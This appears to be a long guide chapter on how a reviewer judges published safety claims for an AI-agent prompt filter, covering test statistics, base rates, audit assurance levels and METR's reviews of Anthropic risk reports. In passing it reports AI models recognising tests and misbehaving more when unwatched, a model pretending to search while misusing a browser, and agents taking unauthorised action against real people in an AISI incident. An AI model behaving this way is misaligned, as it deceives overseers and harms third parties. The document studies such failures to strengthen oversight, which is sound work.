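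In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held, although cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated testing, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the rule for recognising a failure are trustworthy. AI agents present the same problem. The filter's developer might be able to run 30,000 simulated sessions in a weekend and bring the limit down to 0.01%, but that limit would apply only to sessions like those. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

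A more skilful test can sometimes replace a larger one. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. To use this argument for the filter, testers would have to measure how often their campaign beats filters known to be weak. They would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contained.

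### Rare attacks and false alarms

A third of the prompts in the filter's test were attacks, but in real use attacks may be very rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter performs exactly as it did in the test. In a million prompts:

1. There are 100 attacks. The filter catches 98 and misses 2.
2. There are 999,900 ordinary prompts. The filter wrongly blocks 0.8% of them, or about 8,000.
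3. The filter therefore raises about 8,100 alarms, of which 98 are real. That is about 1.2%.

In the test, 490 of 498 alarms were real, or 98.4%. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the share of attacks has changed. If *b* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *s* the block rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

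If one prompt in 100 were an attack, 55% of alarms would be real. The developer can't tell from test results whether 1.2% or 55% applies to a particular customer, because the percentage depends on how often people attack that customer.

A figure of 1.2% may still be acceptable if the filter only asks the user to rephrase. If a staff member spends five minutes on every alarm, 8,100 alarms will take 675 hours, and most customers will give up. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 30,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

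Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from each failure or keep repeating an idea that the filter always blocks, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### When the inputs change

Kaur shows that a clean result on test inputs puts no limit on harm in real use unless something links the two. All the failures could be on inputs that users send every day but the test almost never includes. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real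 attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

Filters have done badly on unfamiliar prompts before. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which do much the same job as the filter. The accuracy of the most accurate model fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones.

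In a well-known medical case, the change was from one set of hospitals to another. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, sold an alert that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In its documentation, Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for the alert, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a study of about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the alert scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, it flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, roughly what the base-rate formula predicts when 7% of all stays involve it.

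Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the alert as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Both the objection and the later advice suggest that a new hospital could not predict from the original scores how well the alert would work there. Michigan learned how well it worked by checking the alert against its own records.

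Evidence from one setting can count partly in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for self-driving cars in which 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting replace about 120 in another. This ratio depends on assumptions about how the settings compare, so it can't carry over to the filter. A developer who wants to count tests done elsewhere has to state and defend similar assumptions.

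The most direct way to predict a model's behavior in real use is to test it on real inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took stored ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these forecasts with the rates after release, and most were within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

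Even so, the method predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common much better than tests made of difficult prompts, at least when the change was large. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

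More simply, the filter's developer could run the filter on stored prompts that a prospective customer's staff sent to agents. The customer may have months of these prompts, and the test would not touch a live system. It would give a realistic false-alarm rate before launch. The block rate would be harder to estimate, because somebody would first have to find the attacks among the prompts.

### When the settings or the users change

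The reviewer tests one version of the filter with one set of options. A customer may connect it to a different agent, let trusted staff bypass it, or raise the blocking threshold after too many complaints. Any of these can change the block rate, but the test report will still give it as 98%. The scope statement identifies the configuration the developer tested, but only the customer's records show which configuration is running.

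False alarms are likely to cause some of these changes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 prompts a day will have about two ordinary requests blocked in a working week. Some people will rephrase blocked prompts until they get through, and learn how to get past the filter. Others will use an agent on a personal account, where there is no filter. The filter would then appear to work well in its own logs, because they don't include the prompts sent from personal accounts.

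Tests with hired participants can show whether people are tempted to switch the filter off, but they can't show how many will do so after six months of working under deadlines. The reviewer can at least ask who is able to switch it off and whether the system records it when they do.

### Agents that recognise a test

A simple filter probably behaves the same in a test as in production, but the AI agents behind it may not. If they behaved well in the 300 sessions because they recognised the test, the clean result makes the filter look better than it is.

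Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, also found that leading models do much better than chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, on the same scale as the sepsis alert.

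These results don't show that a model thinks about being tested while it works. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognized a test. Anthropic found them in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

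Developers more often count how many times a model mentions a test. This is easier, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model that says nothing may still have recognised the test. The report compares how often a language model called Beam made such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic. The levels were similar except in the test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. That exception matters for the filter because the filter's test also consists of attacks.

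A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. As a hypothetical example, a model that misbehaves in 5% of test sessions would meet a limit of 10%, but if it misbehaves 20 percentage points more often in real use, its rate there is 25%. More test sessions of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely.

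How much an agent's ability to recognise tests matters depends on the claim. If an agent leaked a file during a test, that proves a leak can happen, whether or not the agent recognised the test. A stated rate of harm becomes less certain, and a claim that harm stays below some limit may be false if agents restrain themselves in tests. The "never" claim about the filter is a claim of this last kind. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's alignment tests in March 2026, because it expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios.

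More realistic sessions would help. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real traffic. The filter's developer could build its sessions from tasks that customers have given to agents and hide attacks among them.

### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Auditors have long distinguished between whether a control is well designed and whether it works consistently in practice. SOC 2, a US accounting standard for reports on how service companies protect data, has a type of report for each level of testing. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. For the filter, an auditor might conclude in a Type 1 report that the customer's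 system was designed, as of 1 March, to send every prompt through it. In a Type 2 report, the auditor might also conclude that the system did so from March to August.

Even the most careful work in March can't turn the first finding into the second, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Even a clean Type 2 report wouldn't show that the filter catches attacks. The auditor would have checked only that the company ran the filter as described, and a badly trained filter can run without interruption.

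Auditors give reasonable assurance when they have gathered enough evidence for a positive opinion that a statement is right. Limited assurance takes less work, and they report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. "We found no harmful action in 300 sessions" is closer to limited assurance, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for reasonable assurance.

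An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion, which the profession calls a disclaimer. In an adverse opinion, the auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the statement is materially wrong. The claim that the filter is "ready for production" calls for something like a disclaimer, because the reviewer has no evidence either way about whether it will work in production.

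### Four levels of assurance

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how long an audit takes and what it can detect:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
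| 2: moderate | Months | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

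They very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

On this scale, auditors might miss something like the filter's best-of-ten result at level 1, where they take most of a company's statements at face value, but should catch it at level 2. The filter's reviewer can catch it with far less effort, because there is only one small product to examine.

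The higher levels also include more observation of the system in operation. At level 2, auditors confirm that the system they examined is the one in use, and at level 3 they monitor it for years. Deeper access cannot replace this observation. Even a team with access to every file and employee at the filter's developer would find no production records, because nobody has used the filter yet.

### What the absence of incidents shows

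Once a system is in public use, the absence of major incidents is some evidence that it is safe. METR relied on this kind of evidence twice in 2026. In its March review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

The lack of public reports mattered more when METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research. METR found the section's evidence inadequate and accepted its conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. The model had been public for more than two months by the time METR finished that review.

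Such silence is stronger evidence that no incident happened if people would probably have heard about one. If a serious incident would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, silence cuts the odds that one happened by 90%. If the chance is only 10%, silence cuts the odds by only 10%.

A model that could automate a whole field of research would be hard to keep secret, since many users would want to show it off. METR's inference about research therefore seems reasonable, although a company might hide such a success from its competitors. A lack of reports is weaker evidence against sabotage, because successful sabotage goes unnoticed. A few weeks is also a short time for some harms to appear, such as those from a flaw that an agent plants in software for later use.

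Partial monitoring limits what even a careful company can learn. METR noted that Anthropic monitored only 10% of the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and recommended getting closer to 100%. If a company checks a random 10% of sessions and recognises every bad one it sees, it will still miss a single bad session nine times out of ten. It would have a 95% chance of catching at least one only if there were about 29 bad sessions.

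*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident that came to light because the institute's security team was watching for something else. On 28 July, during a routine test of AI agents, the team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The institute then discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Without the security team, the test might have ended with no incident on record.

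No production evidence supports the claim that the filter "has never let an agent cause harm", because the filter has not launched and has had no chance to do so outside a test. After launch, the developer could report that it knows of no incidents, provided it also gives the number of sessions, the period covered and how it looked for incidents. The filter's own log would be a poor source because it would record a missed attack as an ordinary prompt that the filter allowed.

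Staff could read a sample of the allowed prompts, but with two missed attacks per million prompts, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. They would learn more by regularly sending harmless imitation attacks through the live system. That would show whether the filter is on and still blocks those attacks, though real attackers may use others.

### How far each kind of evidence goes

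Developers can fairly object that they can't get production evidence without releasing the product. Requiring it for every claim would keep new safety tools off the market, including good ones. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could begin with less demanding requirements, as long as people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it. The filter's developer could publish its test results now, run a pilot, and make claims about real use only afterward.

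A few customers might pilot the filter for a month in a mode that records what it would block without blocking anything, while their existing protections stay in place. If they send 100,000 ordinary prompts and the false-alarm rate is 0.8%, the pilot would measure that rate to within about 0.06 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether it is under 1% for those customers.

The same pilot would provide very little evidence about attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the pilot would include only about ten. Even if the filter flagged all of them, its true block rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Collecting 500 real attacks would take about five million prompts. The pilot also wouldn't block any prompts, so it couldn't show whether people would work around the filter. A second month with blocking switched on could begin to show that.

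| Evidence | What the reviewer can certify about the filter | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The announcement matches the test records, and the design sends every prompt through the filter | Whether the records are accurate and the design works in practice |
| Rerun | The developer's files produce 490 blocks out of 500 | Whether the test measures the right thing, and results on other prompts |
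| Fresh test | The block rate on new prompts of a stated kind, with a margin of error | How common such attacks are, and how users and agents behave outside a test |
| Pilot | The false-alarm rate for the pilot customers, with stated settings | The block rate for rare attacks, and results for other customers |
| Production records | How often the filter ran and raised alarms, for a stated version, period and group of customers | Attacks that nobody noticed, new kinds of attack, and failures too rare to have occurred yet |

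## Giving a verdict and tying it to the published text

Once the checks are finished, the reviewer has to tell the developer what it may publish. Each claim in the register gets its own verdict, because a single verdict on the whole announcement would either hold back sound claims or let bad ones through. Four verdicts cover most cases:

- Publish: the evidence supports the claim as worded.
- Publish narrower: the evidence supports only part of the claim, so the developer rewrites it to cover that part.
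- Hold: nobody has the necessary evidence yet, but the developer could collect it.
- Withdraw: the evidence contradicts the claim, or the claim gives a false impression that a smaller scope wouldn't correct.

A reviewer who puts a claim on hold should name the evidence that would end the hold. If they write only "more testing needed", the developer can't plan the tests or know when the claim will pass.

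Narrowing a claim can mean giving readers more detail. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may be true, but it implies that the figure is safely below two, when it is close to two and uncertain. A reviewer should ask for the published text to include the estimate and its uncertainty.

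### Why good marks elsewhere don't rescue a claim

A developer that fails one check will tend to point to the ones it passed. Under Samadi's scoring of safety documentation, a document with full marks in seven categories and zero for safeguards and remaining risk would still get 82 out of 100. That looks like a comfortable pass, although readers would learn nothing useful from the document about the remaining risk.

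Similarly, the filter's developer can have complete logs, correct arithmetic and a test that anyone can rerun, but no evidence that the filter is ready for production. If the verdict were an average, good record-keeping would raise the score of the claim that the filter is ready.

The reviewer should decide in advance which checks are essential to each claim. A check is essential if a claim that fails it would be false or unsupported. For the block rate, the log has to contain 490 blocks, and the text has to include the fact that this was the best of ten configurations. A badly labelled chart axis may only need correcting. A reviewer who treats every check as essential will reject sound claims over trivial faults.

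Evidence can still accumulate when it bears on the same question. If 300 sessions are too few, the developer can run 3,000 more, but a clearer description of the original 300 wouldn't help.

### METR's three ratings

In its spring 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR rated the main claims on three separate questions:

- Adequacy of information: does the report explain its evidence clearly, or could the company easily clear up ambiguities by sharing more?
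- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the report represent the strength of its evidence fairly?
- Agreement: does METR think that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supports the claim?

METR also sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR would probably disagree with the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in either review.

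A company can use the separate ratings to see what to fix, which it could not do with a single grade such as "fair". In March, METR considered the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It rated the information sufficient, found significant issues with the reasoning, and rated its own agreement "uncertain". Anthropic had explained its existing evidence well enough but needed better evidence, such as a study of how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Rewriting the passage would not have helped much.

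### A conclusion that is right on inadequate evidence

METR's May 2026 review dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. The updated version of the review rates the main steps in the argument as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
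|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR doubted the middle step because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic's report assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

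METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion without later evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. In that case, it would have asked for much more information and called some of the issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

The severity labels therefore depend partly on what METR knows from other sources. A badly supported claim can avoid the "critical" label if METR has its own reasons to believe it. This makes sense for METR, which wants to tell the public how large the risk is. A release gate determines whether a particular text is published, so it needs a stricter rule. The reviewer should judge whether the evidence cited in the text is enough to support the claim, regardless of what else the reviewer knows.

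Under that rule, the right verdict on "very low" would have changed between February and May. In February much of the outside evidence did not yet exist, so the claim should have been narrower. Anthropic could have written that it judged the risk low, mainly on the basis of a small staff survey, and that the survey could not rule out a substantial chance. By May the reviewer could have passed "very low" once Anthropic cited the outside evidence in the text.

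Holding back a true sentence can be worthwhile because a company will probably reuse its method on the next model, for which the same reassuring conclusion may be false. The margin shrank over the following months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's 15 July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

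### The original and updated reviews

The original May review contained five significant issues and four minor ones. The updated version dropped one of each, both about the staff survey. The significant one was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". This was METR's only objection to the adequacy of the information, so dropping it left no objections on that question. The minor one, the missing word "modest", was an objection to the reasoning. The other four significant issues also concerned the reasoning, and they remained because Anthropic could not fix them by rewording a sentence. For instance, METR still doubted that staff can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work.

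METR published both versions of its March review too. Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. METR directs readers to the earlier version because it reviews the report as METR first received it, and the updated version is milder than the original text deserved.

In March, METR reviewed a revised draft from Anthropic. But in May, it assumed that Anthropic would make certain changes and reviewed the report as if they were already in the text. METR disclosed this and promised another review if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinions.

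It isn't clear that Anthropic ever made the changes. The published February report has no changelog, and no revised version seems to be public. Anthropic (2023) keeps a log of updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy under which it writes these reports. Entries up to 26 May 2026 don't mention a revised risk report, but the log mainly covers the policy itself, so Anthropic could have revised the report without adding an entry.

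If the filter's developer promises a correction, the verdict should remain "publish narrower" until the reviewer has seen the corrected sentence in the text.

### How approval goes stale

An approved text can change within days. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April. On 10 April the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A reviewer who had signed the first version would have approved wording that could be read as a broader claim about the test.

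The reviewer should see every change to the text, including edits that look trivial. In the days after it released the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. On the same day, it changed a description of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", which it said matched the wording of its original promise. The correction to the score hardly matters, but adding "frontier" narrowed the commitment that readers thought they were getting. A developer in a hurry could easily treat both changes as copy-editing.

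A chart can add a claim even when the text doesn't change. Suppose the filter's marketing team adds a bar chart comparing the filter's 98% block rate with a rival's 96%, on an axis that starts at 95%. The filter's bar is three times as tall as the rival's, though the filter blocked only 2 percentage points more. The reviewer didn't approve the comparison or the chart.

Software changes can also make a published claim misleading. After customers complain about false alarms, the developer may release a version that blocks fewer prompts. The announcement still reads "blocked 490 of 500", which is true of the old version, but customers are now downloading the new one.

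New facts can also undermine a text that nobody has edited. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August disclosure that those filters had not covered its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. A reviewer who had approved the February description would have needed to review it again.

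### Permits for one exact version

Tiltack and colleagues proposed PAC-2026 in September 2026 to prevent outdated approvals from being used. They describe a case in which someone approves a claim, an editor then changes its meaning, and the web page omits a limitation. Each record is genuine, but the evidence and approval apply to the old version, so the new claim looks better supported than it is.

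Under the protocol, a developer needs a permit that covers one exact version of the text and allows one act of publication. The permit depends on six checks:

1. The required evidence is present and belongs to this version.
2. The required test runs and files are accounted for.
3. The record states what was measured and what was not.
4. An authorised person approved this exact version, and the approval is still valid.
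5. The page that readers will see matches the approved record.
6. Later challenges, corrections and withdrawals stay linked to the record.

Each check ends in a pass, a specific failure or a finding that something is unverifiable. A permit requires a pass on every applicable check, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. The rules allow gaps that are openly stated. The filter's developer could satisfy the third check by recording "not measured" for performance in real use, but a blank entry would not count as a pass.

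So far, Tiltack and colleagues have mainly tested the logic of the rules. They built ten formal models of the protocol, simplified versions that a computer can explore state by state. The models covered 110,764 distinct safe states, and 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected violations or counterexamples. An in-house test also matched 183 expected results. The researchers then assembled a rival system from existing tools. It lacked three protections, but did as well on the tested cases once they added the missing rules. A company might therefore get much of the benefit without adopting PAC-2026.

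Nobody has yet tested the protocol in the field, and no independent team has shown that it can build a conforming system from the specification alone. Tiltack and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how often outdated approvals cause trouble in publishing. The permit can't correct a reviewer's bad judgement, because it ties a mistaken approval to the text as firmly as a sound one. The page check is also incomplete, because software may find a limitation in a hidden field that no reader will see.

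### A signed statement with an expiry date

A two-person company can get most of this protection from a one-page statement signed by the reviewer. The statement should identify the exact announcement, including its charts, and the version and settings of the filter. A hash of the announcement file would let anyone confirm that the text is the one the reviewer signed. The statement also needs an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the review:

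- Someone changes a word, number or chart in the announcement.
- The developer releases a new version of the filter or changes its default settings.
- A test result turns up that was missing from the developer's list.
- An incident or an outside test contradicts a claim.

Reopening the review needn't mean starting again. The developer sends the change, and the reviewer confirms within, say, two working days whether the verdict still holds. Checking a corrected typo takes a minute, while a new version of the filter requires rerunning the tests, which takes little work for 1,500 prompts.

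The best expiry date is a matter of judgement. A true statement that version 1.2 blocked 490 of 500 prompts in a test will stay true, but readers will take it as a guide to current attacks, and it will become less useful for that as attackers change their methods. Six months seems a reasonable starting point for the filter, or less if new kinds of attack appear quickly.

### The verdict on the filter

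Suppose the reviewer's rerun produced the same counts, and the settings files show that both prompt tests used the same configuration. The reviewer can now close the register:

| ID | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | "Blocks 98% of attacks" | Publish narrower | The evidence covers 500 prompts and the best of ten configurations |
| F2 | "under 1% false alarms" | Publish narrower | The test result was 0.8%, but the true rate could exceed 1% |
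| F3 | "with" | Publish | One configuration produced both figures |
| F4 | "has never let an agent cause harm" | Withdraw | The filter has no record in real use, and nothing shows that it prevented harm in the tests |
| F5 | "is ready for production" | Hold | The developer has no deployment data and no agreed limit on missed attacks |

"Withdraw" seems a better verdict for F4 than "publish narrower", because the sentence credits the filter with preventing harm and a count of harmless sessions doesn't support even a weaker version of that. Another reviewer might choose "publish narrower" because the developer can still report the 300 sessions, but the developer can do that by entering the count in the register as a new claim.

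The hold on F5 ends when the developer has named the agents and tasks it means, agreed on a limit on missed attacks with the people who would bear the losses, tested the frozen filter on new attacks, and run a pilot. The reviewer would then judge a claim such as "ready for agents that draft meeting notes". Even good results might not justify the unqualified claim "ready for production".

The developer rewrites the announcement:

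> In our tests, version 1.2 of the filter blocked 490 of 500 attack prompts and wrongly blocked 8 of 1,000 ordinary prompts. This was the best of ten configurations, so a new test would probably give a lower block rate, perhaps around 97%. No agent took a harmful action in 300 test sessions, but we didn't run any sessions without the filter for comparison. We have no data from real use and don't know how well the filter handles other kinds of attack.

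This version is nearly four times as long as the draft and much less exciting, but a buyer can tell from it that they need to run a trial before relying on the filter.

The reviewer's own statement should be equally plain about its limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, provide a good model. They begin by explaining that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They also disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. For the filter, the statement could read:

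> I reviewed the announcement of 1 December 2026 for version 1.2 of the filter. I reran both prompt tests, compared the settings files, and checked the developer's list of ten configurations against its bills and logs. I read 60 of the 300 session logs and relied on the developer's scoring for the rest. The evidence I examined supports the announcement as worded. At my request, the developer removed claims that the filter is ready for production and that it has never let an agent cause harm. I did not test new attacks, examine the filter's training data or observe real use, and I cannot rule out that the developer ran other tests that left no record. The developer paid me a fixed fee in advance and removed nothing from this statement. My approval expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the announcement or the filter changes.

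The contract should require the developer to link to the full statement wherever it mentions the review. Otherwise the developer will put "independently reviewed" on its sales page without the statement's second paragraph.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

METR's reviews led Anthropic to change some of its text. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, looks for changes to products, which are much harder to make. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

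They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

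The 14% counts only findings for which a company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The other 86% may include flaws that companies fixed without saying so. Companies may have security or legal reasons to say little, so the true response rate is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

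The study is also weak evidence about release gates. The researchers looked at published evaluations, whereas a gate works on drafts and often leaves no public trace. Under their definition, a correction to a risk report, like those that followed METR's reviews, wouldn't count as a response unless the company also changed a model, a safeguard or access. They conclude from other industries, including drugs and transport, that formal duties to respond and follow up could make companies act more consistently. This is plausible, but the study's counts don't test it.

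The filter's contract could require the developer to answer each finding in writing by an agreed date, saying whether it had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or decided to leave the problem alone. The reviewer would publish the answers with the verdict, leaving out any detail that would help attackers. Anyone repeating the Belfer Center's exercise could then tell whether the developer had quietly fixed a problem or had not fixed it.

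### Does review lend unearned credibility?

An outside review could make matters worse if it mainly reassures people. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Anthropic can also revoke any authority it grants. Gyges particularly objects to the suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the supervisors whom regulators place in banks are a precedent for embedded evaluators.

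Anthropic replies that evaluators can examine what the public can't. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and expects evaluators to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

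The first results of that access partly support each side. METR publicly raised the possibility that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, which a reviewer there only for show would be unlikely to do. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

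Gyges is right about authority, and comparing the reviewers to bank supervisors is misleading while the company can end the arrangement. The public may still be better off with the reviews, since METR found errors and weak arguments in reports that Anthropic would have published anyway. The risk of false reassurance depends largely on how a company advertises the review. The filter's reviewer could check this by showing the announcement to a few people with the statement and a few others without it, then asking both groups whether the filter is safe to use in production. If more people say yes after seeing the statement, the reviewer should rewrite it before signing.
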